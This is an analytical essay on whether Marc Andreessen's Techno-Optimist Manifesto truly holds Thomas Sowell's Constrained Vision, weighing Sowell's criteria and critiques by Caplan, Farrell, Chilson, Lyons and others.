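# The Techno-Optimist Manifesto's Appeal to Thomas Sowell's Constrained Vision

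## What the manifesto says about utopia

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay by Marc Andreessen in praise of technology, free markets and economic growth. He published it on 16 October 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he founded with Ben Horowitz. Andreessen became known in the 1990s as co-author of Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founder of the browser company Netscape. The manifesto has about 5,200 words in fifteen parts, most of which consist of one-sentence declarations. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" and called the text "an apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress".

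*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argues that artificial intelligence and cheap energy can bring almost limitless abundance. In the ninth part, Andreessen denies that he is a utopian and bases the denial on the ideas of the American economist Thomas Sowell. Sowell's book *A Conflict of Visions* (1987) contrasts a Constrained Vision, which takes the moral and intellectual limits of human beings as permanent, with an Unconstrained Vision, which holds that reason and better institutions can largely overcome them. Critics, several of them on the political right, reply that the rest of the manifesto contradicts his appeal to the Constrained Vision.

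In this dispute, "utopian" can mean believing that people can be perfected or expecting a future almost free of scarcity. Andreessen could reject one of these beliefs and still hold the other, so it matters which one he is denying.

### The passage

Andreessen denies being a utopian in a section headed "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", which is six sentences and about a hundred words long. It immediately follows the part on abundance, which ends with life spreading to the stars, and begins with "However". Andreessen seems to expect that readers will already have taken him for a utopian.

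The Techno-Optimist Manifesto begins its discussion of utopia with the statement "we are not Utopians." Its stated reason, in the second sentence, is that techno-optimists are adherents of "what Thomas Sowell calls the Constrained Vision". The manifesto does not cite a book or page.

The manifesto defines the Constrained Vision as "taking people as they are", checking ideas against evidence, and leaving everyone free to choose for themselves. It contrasts this with the Unconstrained Vision "of Utopia, Communism, and Expertise". Andreessen admires engineers and scientists throughout the manifesto, but he objects to experts who make decisions for other people and face no consequences for being wrong. In a later passage, he attacks the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" for "playing God with everyone else's lives". His definition omits trade-offs, in which more of one good thing means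 less of another, although they are central to Sowell's own account.

Andreessen next states a belief in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". He is probably rejecting predictions of catastrophe here, including those about AI, though he does not say whose apocalypse he means. Elsewhere he complains that Frankenstein and Terminator haunt our nightmares, and he lists "existential risk" first among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

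In the fifth sentence, Andreessen says that change only happens "on the margin", an economist's term that means through small adjustments to what already exists, such as one more worker or a slightly lower price. He adds that a lot of change "across a very large margin can lead to big outcomes". He therefore limits the size of each step but not where the steps may lead.

In the last sentence, Andreessen says that techno-optimists are not utopian but believe in what Brad DeLong terms "slouching toward Utopia". Andreessen explains the phrase as "doing the best fallen humanity can do, making things better as we go". "Fallen" comes from Christian teaching about sin, and it fits with the promise to take people as they are.

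### DeLong's slouch

DeLong is an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former Treasury official in the Clinton administration. His book *Slouching Towards Utopia*, published in September 2022, is a history of the years 1870 to 2010. Rao writes in *Book Review* that the title refers to a W. B. Yeats poem by way of a Joan Didion essay. The poem, "The Second Coming", uses "slouches" unflatteringly to describe a beast moving towards Bethlehem.

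DeLong's book starts from the puzzle of why rapid technological progress has not produced a paradise. In *Our Ancestors Thought We'd Build an Economic Paradise. Instead We Got 2022*, he estimates that technology advanced by perhaps 0.05% a year before 1500 and 0.45% a year in the century before 1870. Since then the average has been 2.1%, which roughly doubles humanity's technical powers every generation. He credits the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and the global market. People in 1870 who foresaw all this would have expected their descendants to build a paradise. DeLong compares the economy to a pie. Everyone had assumed that baking a big enough one was the hard part, and that slicing it (sharing the wealth) and tasting it (using it to live well) would be easy. In conversation with Kabaservice and Lindsey (2023), in *Slouching towards Utopia, with Brad DeLong*, he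 called the failure to do either "a very sad verdict on humanity".

DeLong's explanation contrasts Friedrich Hayek with Karl Polanyi. Hayek saw that markets are extraordinarily good at finding solutions, and thought people should be content with what markets gave them. Polanyi saw that they would not be, because markets recognise only property rights, while people believe they also have rights to a community, an income and some stability. When markets failed to provide these, one social explosion followed another. DeLong writes in his short summaries of *Slouching Towards Utopia* that only a "shotgun marriage" of Hayek's market to Polanyi's society, blessed by John Maynard Keynes, let humanity "even slouch towards utopia". The social democracy of the decades after the Second World War came closest, but it broke down in the 1970s.

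Andreessen is partly right. A blurb for DeLong's *Slouching Towards Utopia* on Leigh Bureau's site describes the century as "less a march of progress than a slouch in the right direction", and Andreessen reads the title in roughly that way, as flawed people stumbling towards something better. But he leaves out why they stumble. In a later interview he called the phrase DeLong's "description of capitalism", whereas DeLong thinks capitalism alone did not achieve even a slouch. DeLong also reports Polanyi's view that Hayek's market order was itself a "stark utopia". Andreessen therefore supports his claim to modesty with a phrase from a book in which the free market, left to itself, is one of the failed utopias.

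The two men also use the phrase differently. DeLong uses it to describe what happened between 1870 and 2010, and Rao notes that DeLong declines to say whether the slouching continues. Andreessen makes it an article of faith about the future. He does not claim DeLong as an ally on everything, and he writes in the manifesto that profits do not conflict with a welfare system that "protects the vulnerable". But he expects markets to pay for that system, and he does not discuss rights that markets fail to recognise.

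### Enemies and patron saints

Andreessen returns to utopia in the thirteenth part, "The Enemy". He says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and lists three of them in one line: the Unconstrained Vision, which Sowell described but does not hold, Alexandre Kojève's "Universal and Homogeneous State" and Thomas More's *Utopia*. More's 1516 book describes an imaginary island without private property. Kojève, a Russian-born French philosopher, wrote of a single world state in which history would end. Both describe a final political order, which suggests that by "Utopia" Andreessen means a way of governing people more than a level of wealth.

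Sowell's name appears once more at the end of the manifesto, in an alphabetical list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" that Andreessen offers "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". The list mixes economists such as Hayek, Milton Friedman and DeLong with Friedrich Nietzsche, the Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

### The promises around the passage

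Most of the manifesto's large promises stand in the three parts just before the denial, "Intelligence", "Energy" and "Abundance", though a few come earlier:

- **Problems in general.** No material problem exists, whether nature or technology created it, "that cannot be solved with more technology".
- **AI.** It is "best thought of as a universal problem solver". It can put an end to many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and slowing it down will therefore cost lives.
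- **Intelligence.** Humanity is "poised for an intelligence takeoff that will expand our capabilities to unimagined heights".
- **Energy.** Everyone should rise to the consumption of the rich countries. Those countries should then increase their own energy a thousandfold, and everyone else should follow.
- **Prices.** If intelligence and energy become "too cheap to meter", all physical goods will end up "as cheap as pencils". As many prices as possible should fall to effectively zero.
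- **Growth.** The "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation never ends and "spirals continuously upward".
- **Population.** The world can "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more", and go far beyond that once people settle other planets.

These statements are of different kinds. The intelligence takeoff is a forecast, while the thousandfold increase in energy is a goal, worded with "should". The claim about pencils is conditional on an "if", and the 50 billion people are a possibility. Critics who quote them all as predictions slightly overstate the manifesto's certainty, although Andreessen gives no dates, odds or costs for any of them.

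Nearly all of the manifesto's promises concern material things. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says that abundance "opens the space" for religion, politics and choices about how to live, without saying what people should choose. The section after his denial of utopianism, "Becoming Technological Supermen", comes closer to addressing human character. In it he declares a belief in "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" into people who can advance technology. His examples are more modest than the heading: technical education, practical skills, and working in teams.

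### What Andreessen has said since

Five days after the manifesto appeared, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*, took listeners' questions about it on their podcast. The firm aired the episode again in January 2026. In the transcript, StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen says "I'm not a utopian" and explains that people can use any technology for good or ill, beginning with fire, which early humans used to keep warm and to burn down their enemies' cities. He later says there is "no utopianism here" because many people will go on doing jobs they dislike. He also calls the economist Julian Simon's view that humanity will never run out of resources "not necessarily utopian", because resources will still cost money. That remark is about scarcity rather than human nature, so he has disclaimed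 the second sense of the word at least once, as well as the first. He also says that expecting technology and markets to settle the meaning of life asks too much of them.

Andreessen gave a fuller account of Sowell in a November 2023 interview with James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist* and said he had yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with. In the transcript, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen names *A Conflict of Visions* and says the book made the whole argument over technology easy for him to understand. He says that in the constrained vision, "humans are fallible, imperfect, and flawed", and people try to be practical and make things somewhat better on the margin. He describes the unconstrained vision as the theory of "a fundamentally revolutionized world" in which capitalism is gone, a "selfless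 state" uses technology on behalf of the people, and a global government has ended war.

This is narrower than the manifesto's definition because it omits testing ideas and leaving people free to choose. It is also much wider, because Andreessen now applies the two visions to every dispute he cares about: capitalism against socialism, liberalism against authoritarianism, and "tech stagnation versus innovation every step of the way". On that reading, anyone who wants to slow a technology down is on the unconstrained side almost by definition. That is a large claim to base on Sowell, and Andreessen's only support for it is the observation that people's views on nuclear power predict their views on most other things.

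Pethokoukis then put the critics' charge to him: "You have the unconstrained vision." Andreessen answered with DeLong's phrase. He said he has in mind "not a vision of a perfect world, but a better world", and that all human beings are deeply flawed, including technologists, as are the things they build. Nobody, he said, lives in a world of "people with perfect motives" or of a single wise government. He had no objection to big long-term goals, but said the work happens in small steps because "some fallible human being" has to sit down and write the code or design the rocket. He compared this to *Marginal Revolution*, the title of economist Tyler Cowen's blog.

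The answer directly addresses the belief that people can be perfected. It barely addresses the other sense of "utopian", a future of nearly free goods, except to call that future better but not perfect. When Pethokoukis turned to AI, Andreessen said that all new technologies bring risks and that admitting this "is part of not being utopian". A few minutes later he said that human problem-solving is "fundamentally limited by our own intrinsic capability", and that joining people to machines offers "a step-function upgrade in human intelligence".

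Near the end of the interview, Pethokoukis asked Andreessen why he was confident that the next fifty years would not disappoint as the last fifty had. Andreessen replied, "Well, we probably will have another 50 years," and added that this was further proof he was not a utopian.

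## What Sowell means by the two visions

Sowell begins *A Conflict of Visions* (1987) by observing that the same people often take opposite sides on issues that have little to do with one another, such as military spending, drug laws, monetary policy and education. He thinks this happens too often to be chance and is too disorderly to be a plot. He attributes it to different assumptions about how the world works, which the opponents seldom state and may never have examined. He calls such a set of assumptions a vision.

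A vision in Sowell's book is "a sense of causation", closer to a hunch than to a theory, that people have before they start to reason. They build theories on it, draw predictions from the theories, and can then check the predictions against evidence. Sowell excludes the common meaning of a vision as a hoped-for future. Such hopes may follow from a vision, but they are not part of it, so two people could want the same future and still have opposite visions. In the preface to the revised edition of 2007, he says he is not trying to decide which vision is right. He leaves that to two other books, *The Vision of the Anointed* and *The Quest for Cosmic Justice*.

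### Which limits Sowell means

According to Sowell, people with the Constrained Vision trace the evils of the world to human limits, in that everyone is self-centred and knows very little. People with the Unconstrained Vision trace the same evils to foolish or immoral choices and to bad institutions. Both sides can agree that people behave badly now, but they disagree about whether people always will.

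The limits that matter most to Sowell are therefore limits on people, rather than on land, energy or output. He says that natural limits are important "largely through the constraints of human nature", and illustrates this with a dispute about food in which both sides accepted the natural limit but disagreed about human behaviour. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus, attacking the English political philosopher William Godwin, argued that population would always press against the food supply. Godwin readily accepted that people need food and that their numbers could in theory outgrow it, but he expected them to see the danger and have fewer children.

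Scarcity is a secondary part of the definition. Sowell sets two conditions for a Constrained Vision. People's resources, "both internal and external", must fall short of their desires, which include justice and love as well as goods. People must also be unwilling to keep their desires within what is available unless something such as prices or moral tradition forces them to. He calls the shortfall "necessary but not sufficient". In the world Godwin looked forward to, everyone would understand the shortage and willingly take only a fair share, so no institution would have to impose one. The limits must also apply to everybody, including "the wisest thinker, the noblest leader".

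Sowell describes the two visions as parts of a continuum, and says that virtually nobody believes human beings are wholly constrained or wholly unconstrained. A thinker's place on the continuum depends much more on whether human limits affect the theory's conclusions than on isolated remarks about human nature.

### The little finger and the earthquake

In *Visions of Man* (1987), Reason's extract from the book, Sowell illustrates the contrast with a passage from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith imagines that an earthquake swallows up China. A humane European with no connection to the place would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and perhaps speculate about the effect on trade. Then he would go back to his business or pleasure as calmly as if nothing had happened. But he would not sleep tonight if he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow.

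Smith doesn't scold this man or hope to reform him. He says that if the European could feel the full pain of the Chinese, it would make him miserable and do them no good. Smith wants to explain why such people often behave decently, even against their own interests. His answer is that they act more from principle or a sense of honour than from love of their neighbour. Reason's extract treats these motives as a system of moral incentives that gets self-regarding people to behave well without changing their nature. Smith later applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Wealth of Nations*. He accused capitalists of "mean rapacity", but thought that competition made them useful to the public anyway. He wrote that the benefit a capitalist brought to the public was "no part of his intention".

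Godwin's *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) is Sowell's clearest example of the Unconstrained Vision. Godwin conceded that people often put themselves first, but blamed their circumstances rather than their nature. He wrote that someone who can benefit a thousand others should remember that he is "only an atom in the comparison" and reason accordingly. He also distrusted the incentives that Smith relied on, because he thought rewards encouraged the selfishness they were meant to manage. Sowell points out that Godwin had names for intended good (virtue), intended harm (vice) and unintended harm (negligence), but none for unintended good, which is the main subject of Smith's economics.

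Godwin called people "perfectible", meaning that they could keep improving with no limit that anyone could specify, not that they would ever become perfect. So a person can say that the world will never be perfect and still hold the Unconstrained Vision.

### Trade-offs and solutions

Sowell says a hallmark of the Constrained Vision is that it "deals in trade-offs rather than solutions". By a solution he means a state of affairs in which people no longer have to make the trade-off, even if getting there required sacrifices. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment mathematician and philosopher, hoped that people would eventually do by inclination what now takes effort and sacrifice. Society would then have solved the problem of selfishness. If people stay selfish, it has to keep using laws, punishments and prices, all of which have drawbacks.

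Because a solution would end the trade-off for good, it can seem to justify almost any temporary sacrifice. Sowell's example is Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that he "would have seen half the earth desolated" rather than have the French Revolution fail, though he later turned against it. *The Federalist Papers*, which defended the proposed American constitution, assumed that nobody could ever be completely trusted with power and so argued for checks and balances. Condorcet saw these as a needless source of inertia. People with the Unconstrained Vision also look for the special causes of war, poverty and crime, while people with the Constrained Vision look for the special causes of peace, wealth and obedience to the law.

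Later in the book, however, Sowell says that the contrast between trade-offs and solutions is "suggestive but not decisive". A central planning commission can weigh trade-offs too. The philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* is about the trade-off between equality and material well-being, but Sowell still classes it as unconstrained because Rawls has "society" choose the balance for everyone. Sowell therefore also distinguishes the visions by who makes the trade-off and by what method.

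### Who decides, and how

Sowell's test has two parts. The *locus of discretion* is who makes a decision, whether each person for himself or some people on behalf of society. The *mode of discretion* is how they make it, whether through evolved experience, such as custom and prices, or through explicit reasoning. In the Constrained Vision, individuals decide for their own benefit, and their dealings produce a result for society that no one chose. In the Unconstrained Vision, people Sowell calls surrogates decide deliberately, for the common good and for reasons they can state.

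Suppose, for example, that a bad harvest makes wheat scarce. In a town with competing bakeries, flour gets more expensive, bakers raise their prices, and some shoppers buy less bread or switch to potatoes. The shoppers don't need to know about the harvest, and nobody has decided how much bread the town should eat. Each baker and shopper makes their own decisions (the locus), guided by a price that reflects what many people know and want (the mode).

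Suppose instead that a government board fixes the price of bread. Its members collect figures on costs and household budgets, discuss what families can afford, and publish their reasons. The locus is the board, acting for the town, and the mode is explicit reasoning. The board may well be making a real trade-off between cheap bread and farmers' incomes, but its way of working still belongs to the Unconstrained Vision.

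The preference for prices over boards depends on the view that most useful knowledge is experience, spread across millions of people and passed on in prices, habits and traditions that nobody could fully put into words. Sowell follows Hayek and the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke in this. Burke thought each person's stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". Godwin thought experience was overrated compared with "a cultivated mind", and wanted educated and reflective people to guide the rest.

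In *Unconstrained Ideology*, a hostile review in the *National Black Law Journal*, Kupers objects that this trust in evolved institutions is circular. Institutions are said to survive because they work, and their survival is the evidence that they work. He also asks whether an invention such as the stirrup is part of the social system or part of the environment to which the system adapts. The circularity objection is a good one against anyone who takes survival as proof that an institution is the best available, but not all of Sowell's constrained thinkers go that far. Burke saw traditions as tested but fallible, and both he and Smith opposed slavery and supported freedom for the American colonies.

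### Hybrid visions

Sowell accepts that some philosophies do not fall clearly under either vision, because the two parts of the test give different results. He calls Marxism a hybrid because it is constrained about the past and unconstrained about the future. Marx explained history much as Smith explained markets, as the result of forces that nobody controlled. His collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote that what emerges from everyone's conflicting wills is "something that no one willed". Marx also thought capitalism had been necessary for a time, because nothing better was yet possible.

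Smith and Burke thought human nature fixed the limits permanently, but Marx thought they were ultimately limits on material production, which science and technology would push back until communism became possible. People could then plan their society together, and goods would go to each "according to his needs". Kupers doubts that "hybrid" is the right label, since Marxists believe that people can and should reshape institutions by reason. Sowell partly agrees, saying that Marxism is an unconstrained vision as a programme for present-day politics.

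The psychologist Steven Pinker renamed the two visions in *The Blank Slate* (2002). According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, he calls the Constrained Vision "tragic" and the Unconstrained Vision "utopian". Pinker's "utopian" describes a view of human nature, not how plentiful goods will be.

### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, who also supports free markets, gives the most thorough criticism in *Thomas Sowell's A Conflict of Visions*. He thinks Sowell describes both sides reasonably fairly. He mainly objects that Sowell sorts people in two ways, by the two-part test and by a much broader description of human nature, and switches between them when they give different results.

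The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes is the clearest example. He thought people so dangerous to one another that only a powerful ruler could keep the peace. Sowell classes him as constrained, which fits the broad description. But Hobbes is unconstrained on both parts of the two-part test, because his sovereign decides for the whole society and he justifies the arrangement by explicit reasoning. The table compares him with three others, largely as Caplan reads them.

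| Thinker | Can people outgrow selfishness? | Who decides? | How? | Sowell's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | No | Individuals | Evolved experience | Constrained |
| Hobbes | No | The sovereign | Explicit reasoning | Constrained |
| Rawls | Not to any great extent | "Society" | Explicit reasoning | Unconstrained |
| Godwin | Yes | Individuals | Explicit reasoning | Unconstrained |

Hobbes and Rawls give almost the same answers, but Sowell assigns them to opposite visions. It is hard to see how a single standard could justify both classifications.

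Caplan has several other objections:

- **Tradition can conflict with individual choice.** In a country with a long tradition of central control, a believer in the Constrained Vision must give up either respect for tradition or the belief that individuals should decide. Sowell raises the Soviet Union as such a case himself and admits "a very real philosophic difficulty", but he does not resolve it.
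- **Important movements fit neither vision.** Fascists and many religious fundamentalists reject both reason and inherited custom. European conservatives respected tradition but admired a strong central state and disliked free markets.
- **Some of the deductions do not follow.** Sowell links the Constrained Vision with strong national defence, although distrust of concentrated power might be expected to extend to armies. He also says that its adherents judge processes rather than results, yet treats people who defend legal technicalities as "the price we pay for freedom" as unconstrained.
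- **The unconstrained category is too full.** It holds people who disagree violently with one another and have little in common except that they disagree with Sowell.

Caplan suspects that Sowell generalised from the United States after 1945, where supporters of free markets tended to be more pessimistic about human nature. He would prefer to sort people by whether they favour free markets or government control.

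That would move Godwin and Condorcet to the constrained side. Both supported private property and laissez-faire, and Godwin was an anarchist. Caplan says Sowell ignores half of his own test when he calls Godwin unconstrained.

Sowell answers that Godwin wanted each person to aim directly at the general good. In the bread example, Smith's baker charges what the market will bear, while Godwin's voluntarily charges the price he thinks would do the town the most good. Godwin's baker is free of the government but acts as a surrogate for society, which Sowell finds "substantively much closer to modern socialism" than to modern libertarianism. Sowell adds that if Godwin had thought reason slightly weaker or selfishness slightly more stubborn, his arguments could have supported a government that redistributed wealth.

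Caplan finds this unconvincing, but it is better than he allows. Sowell's definition of the Constrained Vision already required individuals to decide for their own benefit, so Sowell did not add this requirement to defend his classification of Godwin. The requirement does make the test harder to apply, because one has to know what the person deciding is aiming at as well as who that person is. It also does not help with the case of Hobbes.

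The economist Arnold Kling defended Sowell in 2009 on Econlib, an economics website. Kling argued that everyone likes markets when they deliver the desired result, and that the two visions differ when they don't. People with the Unconstrained Vision then want experts to fix the outcome, while people with the Constrained Vision leave the market alone because they think the experts know no more than anyone else. Kling had earlier summarised the book on Econlib as an account of right against left, and several readers objected. Sowell would have agreed with them, since he warns against equating the visions with left and right and says that modern libertarians, despite their debt to Smith and Hayek, are in some ways closer to Godwin.

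A person can favour markets without holding the Constrained Vision. Smith and Godwin both wanted the government to leave trade largely alone, Smith because he thought nobody was wise or good enough to direct everyone else's business, and Godwin because he thought people would one day be good enough not to need directing.

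## Whether the manifesto shares Sowell's view of people, markets and tradition

### People as they are

Andreessen's case for markets starts from a low opinion of people. He writes that markets do not need people to be perfect "or even well intentioned", and that this is good "because, have you met people?" He then quotes Smith's remark that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not kindness. Andreessen uses Smith as Sowell does, to explain how people can serve one another while remaining selfish.

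Other parts of the manifesto follow the same reasoning. Andreessen borrows the economist David Friedman's idea that people do things for others only out of love, for money or under force. He argues that love "doesn't scale" and force has failed, so an economy has to run on money. His "ultimate moral defense of markets" is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". He also thinks people can put their natural drive to gain territory into building technology. Each time he redirects a drive instead of trying to change it, which is what Sowell means by relying on incentives rather than dispositions.

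Andreessen's objection to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, also fits the Constrained Vision. He says it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". In Sowell's account, people with the Constrained Vision ask how a subsidy will change behaviour later on, while those with the Unconstrained Vision see it as a direct way to raise living standards.

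Andreessen is less consistent when he explains why anyone opposes technology. He blames "zombie ideas", says the people who hold them suffer from resentment, and promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted. Smith would hardly have needed a special explanation for the opposition, since people who stand to lose from a change usually resist it. The belief that opposition comes from error and that a good explanation will end it is closer to Godwin's view.

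The call for "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" is the hardest passage to reconcile with Sowell. It could mean learning skills or remaking people, but Andreessen's examples, such as technical education, suggest he means skills. Someone who learns to weld or write software gains an ability, but would still worry more about losing a little finger than about an earthquake in China. The people being transformed are also volunteers. Levin (2024), in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, observes that technological utopians are often obsessed with extending their own lives or freezing their bodies for later revival, but finds Andreessen "genuinely immune" to this.

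Some of what Andreessen asks for concerns character. He wants people to aspire to build "something greater than oneself", and he ranks the satisfaction of building above wealth and fame. But Smith also thought that honour and principle moved people, and Andreessen does not make his economy depend on these higher motives. On balance the passage is about skills and ambition. Sowell's distinction depends on whether people can outgrow selfishness, and nothing in the passage implies that they will.

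### Who decides

Andreessen writes that "Hayek's Knowledge Problem overwhelms any centralized economic system". He means Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the scattered facts needed to run an economy. A shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a cheaper brand, and a driver knows which road floods in March. Much of this knowledge is never written down, and some of it is out of date within a week.

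Andreessen says more bluntly that the centre "knows nothing". He wants "the people with actual information making decisions", and he accuses experts who decide for others of "playing God". His answer to Sowell's question about the locus of discretion is clearly that individuals should decide for themselves and nobody should decide on behalf of society.

Farrell still thinks the appeal to Hayek is odd, because Hayek attacked what he called the "religion of the engineers", meaning the followers of the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon, who wanted an elite to remake society on engineering principles. Hayek quotes one of their journals as saying that humanity's destiny was to "exploit and modify external nature". Farrell compares this to Andreessen's belief in "overcoming nature". He grants that the old religion glorified the state while the new one glorifies markets, but thinks the similarities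 matter at least as much. He says believers in both use a grand future to dismiss present disagreements and treat opponents of a "tiny self-elected elite" as enemies of progress.

This comparison is fair as a description of the manifesto's tone. On Sowell's test, though, the difference that Farrell grants matters more than the similarities, because the locus of discretion is the choice between the state and the market, and people who are equally keen to master nature can disagree about that choice.

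Andreessen is inconsistent in one place. He recalls that in 1973 President Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, and comments, "Nixon was right". The knowledge problem implies that nobody, including a president, can judge well how many power stations a country will need in 27 years' time. Andreessen may only mean that the government should have let companies build the plants, since he goes on to complain of ideas that "effectively outlawed fission". But he praises the target itself and never asks how Nixon could have known the right number.

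Andreessen also calls advancing technology "one of the most virtuous things that we can do". A founder who works for that reason is more like Godwin's baker, who aims directly at the general good, than Smith's. But he also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. The rest goes to everyone else whatever the creators intended, which is the unintended benefit Smith described.

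The limits Sowell describes have to apply to founders and investors as well as to planners. Andreessen accepts this in principle, since "market discipline" means that sellers who misjudge their buyers must learn or leave the market. In *The Unproductive Entrepreneurship*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner describes how investors such as Andreessen put a lot of money into cryptocurrencies and predicted that American "hyperinflation" would make people switch to them. When inflation did jump, cryptocurrencies crashed. The crash is an example of market discipline, but Drezner adds that the lightly regulated market also produced many frauds on people who knew less than the sellers. Smith, as Sowell reads him, relied on a framework of laws as well as on competition, whereas Andreessen discusses competition at length and says almost nothing about the laws.

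### Two meanings of freedom

Sowell also says that the two visions define freedom differently. In the Constrained Vision, people are free when nobody else puts obstacles in their way. Hayek, for example, meant freedom from coercion by other people, not release from "circumstances". In the Unconstrained Vision, freedom also requires the means to do what one wants. The philosopher John Dewey called freedom "the effective power to do specific things".

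Andreessen uses Hayek's meaning of freedom when he speaks of liberating people to make their own choices. He later switches to Dewey's meaning, when he concedes that machines take some choices away from people but says that the "freedom to create our lives" that comes with material abundance more than makes up for it. By Hayek's definition, a poor man whom nobody coerces is already free, and cheap energy can make him richer but not freer. A believer in the Constrained Vision can still welcome the wealth, so the slip does little to weaken Andreessen's case for markets. It does affect his case for technology, because there he presents abundance as a form of liberation.

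### "Blind deference to tradition"

The manifesto differs most from Sowell's constrained vision on the mode of discretion, or how people reach decisions. Constrained thinkers trust evolved experience, including custom. Andreessen lists "blind deference to tradition" among his enemies. He praises "rebelling against the status quo" and "leaps into the unknown", and he wants to jettison the Precautionary Principle "with extreme prejudice".

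A defender can answer much of this. The word "blind" is a real qualification, and Burke, who thought traditions fallible, did not ask for blind deference either. The Precautionary Principle, under which people hold back a new technology until they have good grounds to think it safe, is not a tradition. Andreessen says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. Officials who apply it decide for everyone else by explicit reasoning, which puts it on the unconstrained side of Sowell's test.

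The defender can also say that trial and error in markets is itself an evolved process. Sowell lists "market economies, social traditions, constitutional law" together as processes that work without anyone mastering their complexity, and adds that the Constrained Vision expects progress to continue in the same way. Andreessen calls the market an "exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system" and compares competition between ideas to natural selection. An engineer may design a product by explicit reasoning, but buyers then decide whether it survives, and nobody plans the overall result. Enthusiasm for invention is therefore compatible with the Constrained Vision.

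Market feedback works only for things that people buy and sell. If a phone is bad, buyers reject it and the maker finds out. Nobody buys or sells the custom of keeping promises or looking after elderly parents, and if a popular product weakens such a custom, its price does not reflect the loss. For Sowell, prices limit how much each person consumes, while moral traditions limit "the amount of psychic pain people inflict on each other". Andreessen relies on prices and hardly mentions moral traditions. Near the end he writes "We owe the past, and the future", but the people from the past he says he admires are "great technologists and industrialists".

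### Marinetti and high modernism

Andreessen also paraphrases Marinetti's *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, which he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place". In his paraphrase, beauty "exists only in struggle" and technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Andreessen names Marinetti as one of his patron saints but leaves out his call to destroy museums and libraries.

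The paraphrase bothered even Neil Chilson, who likes the manifesto. His Center for Growth and Opportunity essay, *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, defends the manifesto's optimism and ends by saying that it "triggers all the right people". Drezner read the essay in *City Journal*, and RealClearBooks (2023) linked to it on 9 November 2023. Chilson accepts that Andreessen does not believe in human perfectibility, but he finds "a clear tension" between the parts of the manifesto that follow Sowell and the parts that have what he calls a high modernist vibe, and he blames Andreessen for an "unforced error".

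High modernism is a term from the political scientist James C. Scott. In the passage Chilson quotes, Scott describes a "muscle-bound" self-confidence about scientific and technical progress and about "the mastery of nature (including human nature)". Chilson adds that high modernists see no value in the past and want to rebuild society from first principles.

Andreessen has the self-confidence. He calls humanity "the apex predator" and says that "the lightning works for us". The rest of the description fits him less well, because he has no plan for rebuilding society and proposes to change people mostly by training them. Chilson himself suggests that Andreessen wanted to borrow the Futurists' ambition, which seems right.

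The Marinetti passage does not fit well into either of Sowell's visions, because it appeals neither to tested experience nor to argument. Marinetti later became a Fascist, and Sowell excludes fascism from the Unconstrained Vision because it relies on emotional ties and violence instead of articulated reasons. Andreessen's talk of dragons, conquest and the "eros of the train" has some of the same character, without the politics. He could cut the passage without weakening his case for markets, which supports Chilson's view that it was an error rather than the manifesto's real creed.

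### A test for conservatism

N. S. Lyons, a much harsher critic on the right, published *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives* in the newsletter *The Upheaval* on 15 January 2024. Lyons finds in the manifesto none of the "prudence, moderation, or respect for inherited tradition" that conservatives share, and calls it "actively anti-conservative". Lyons argues that if everything in the future will be better than the past, nothing from the past deserves conserving, and sums this up as "A bulldozer for every fence!", an allusion to G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence before finding out why someone put it there.

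Lyons instead classes Andreessen as a right-wing progressive. Such people are on the right because they value hierarchy, including a hierarchy of merit, and progressive because they think the state and civilisation exist to produce as much progress as possible. They favour free markets when markets deliver progress, but would accept an enlightened authoritarian if he delivered more.

If that were true of Andreessen, he would no longer fit the constrained vision on the locus of discretion, because he would support individual choice only as long as it was useful. But Lyons's evidence for it comes from the wider group, some of whom admired China's ability to build quickly. In the manifesto, Andreessen names authoritarianism as an enemy and argues that liberal democracies need strong technology to protect liberty. Lyons also overstates the case by claiming that the manifesto contains "not a word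 about religion". Andreessen mentions religion, though only as one of the things abundance makes room for.

Lyons has a better argument about human nature. Andreessen despises Nietzsche's "Last Man", a comfortable creature without ambition, but doesn't explain how energetic people turned into him. Lyons blames the ease that machines provide, and so thinks more abundance would make things worse. Andreessen has partly conceded this by saying that a basic income would turn people into zoo animals. He would reply that human wants are infinite and there will always be work to do, but that answers the worry about idleness better than the worry about comfort.

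In most of the essay, however, Lyons judges whether the manifesto is conservative rather than whether it shares Sowell's vision. Lyons inserts the word "conservative" before Sowell's name when quoting the manifesto, and refers to the "restrained vision" of conservatism, which is not Sowell's term. Sowell warned against equating his visions with left and right.

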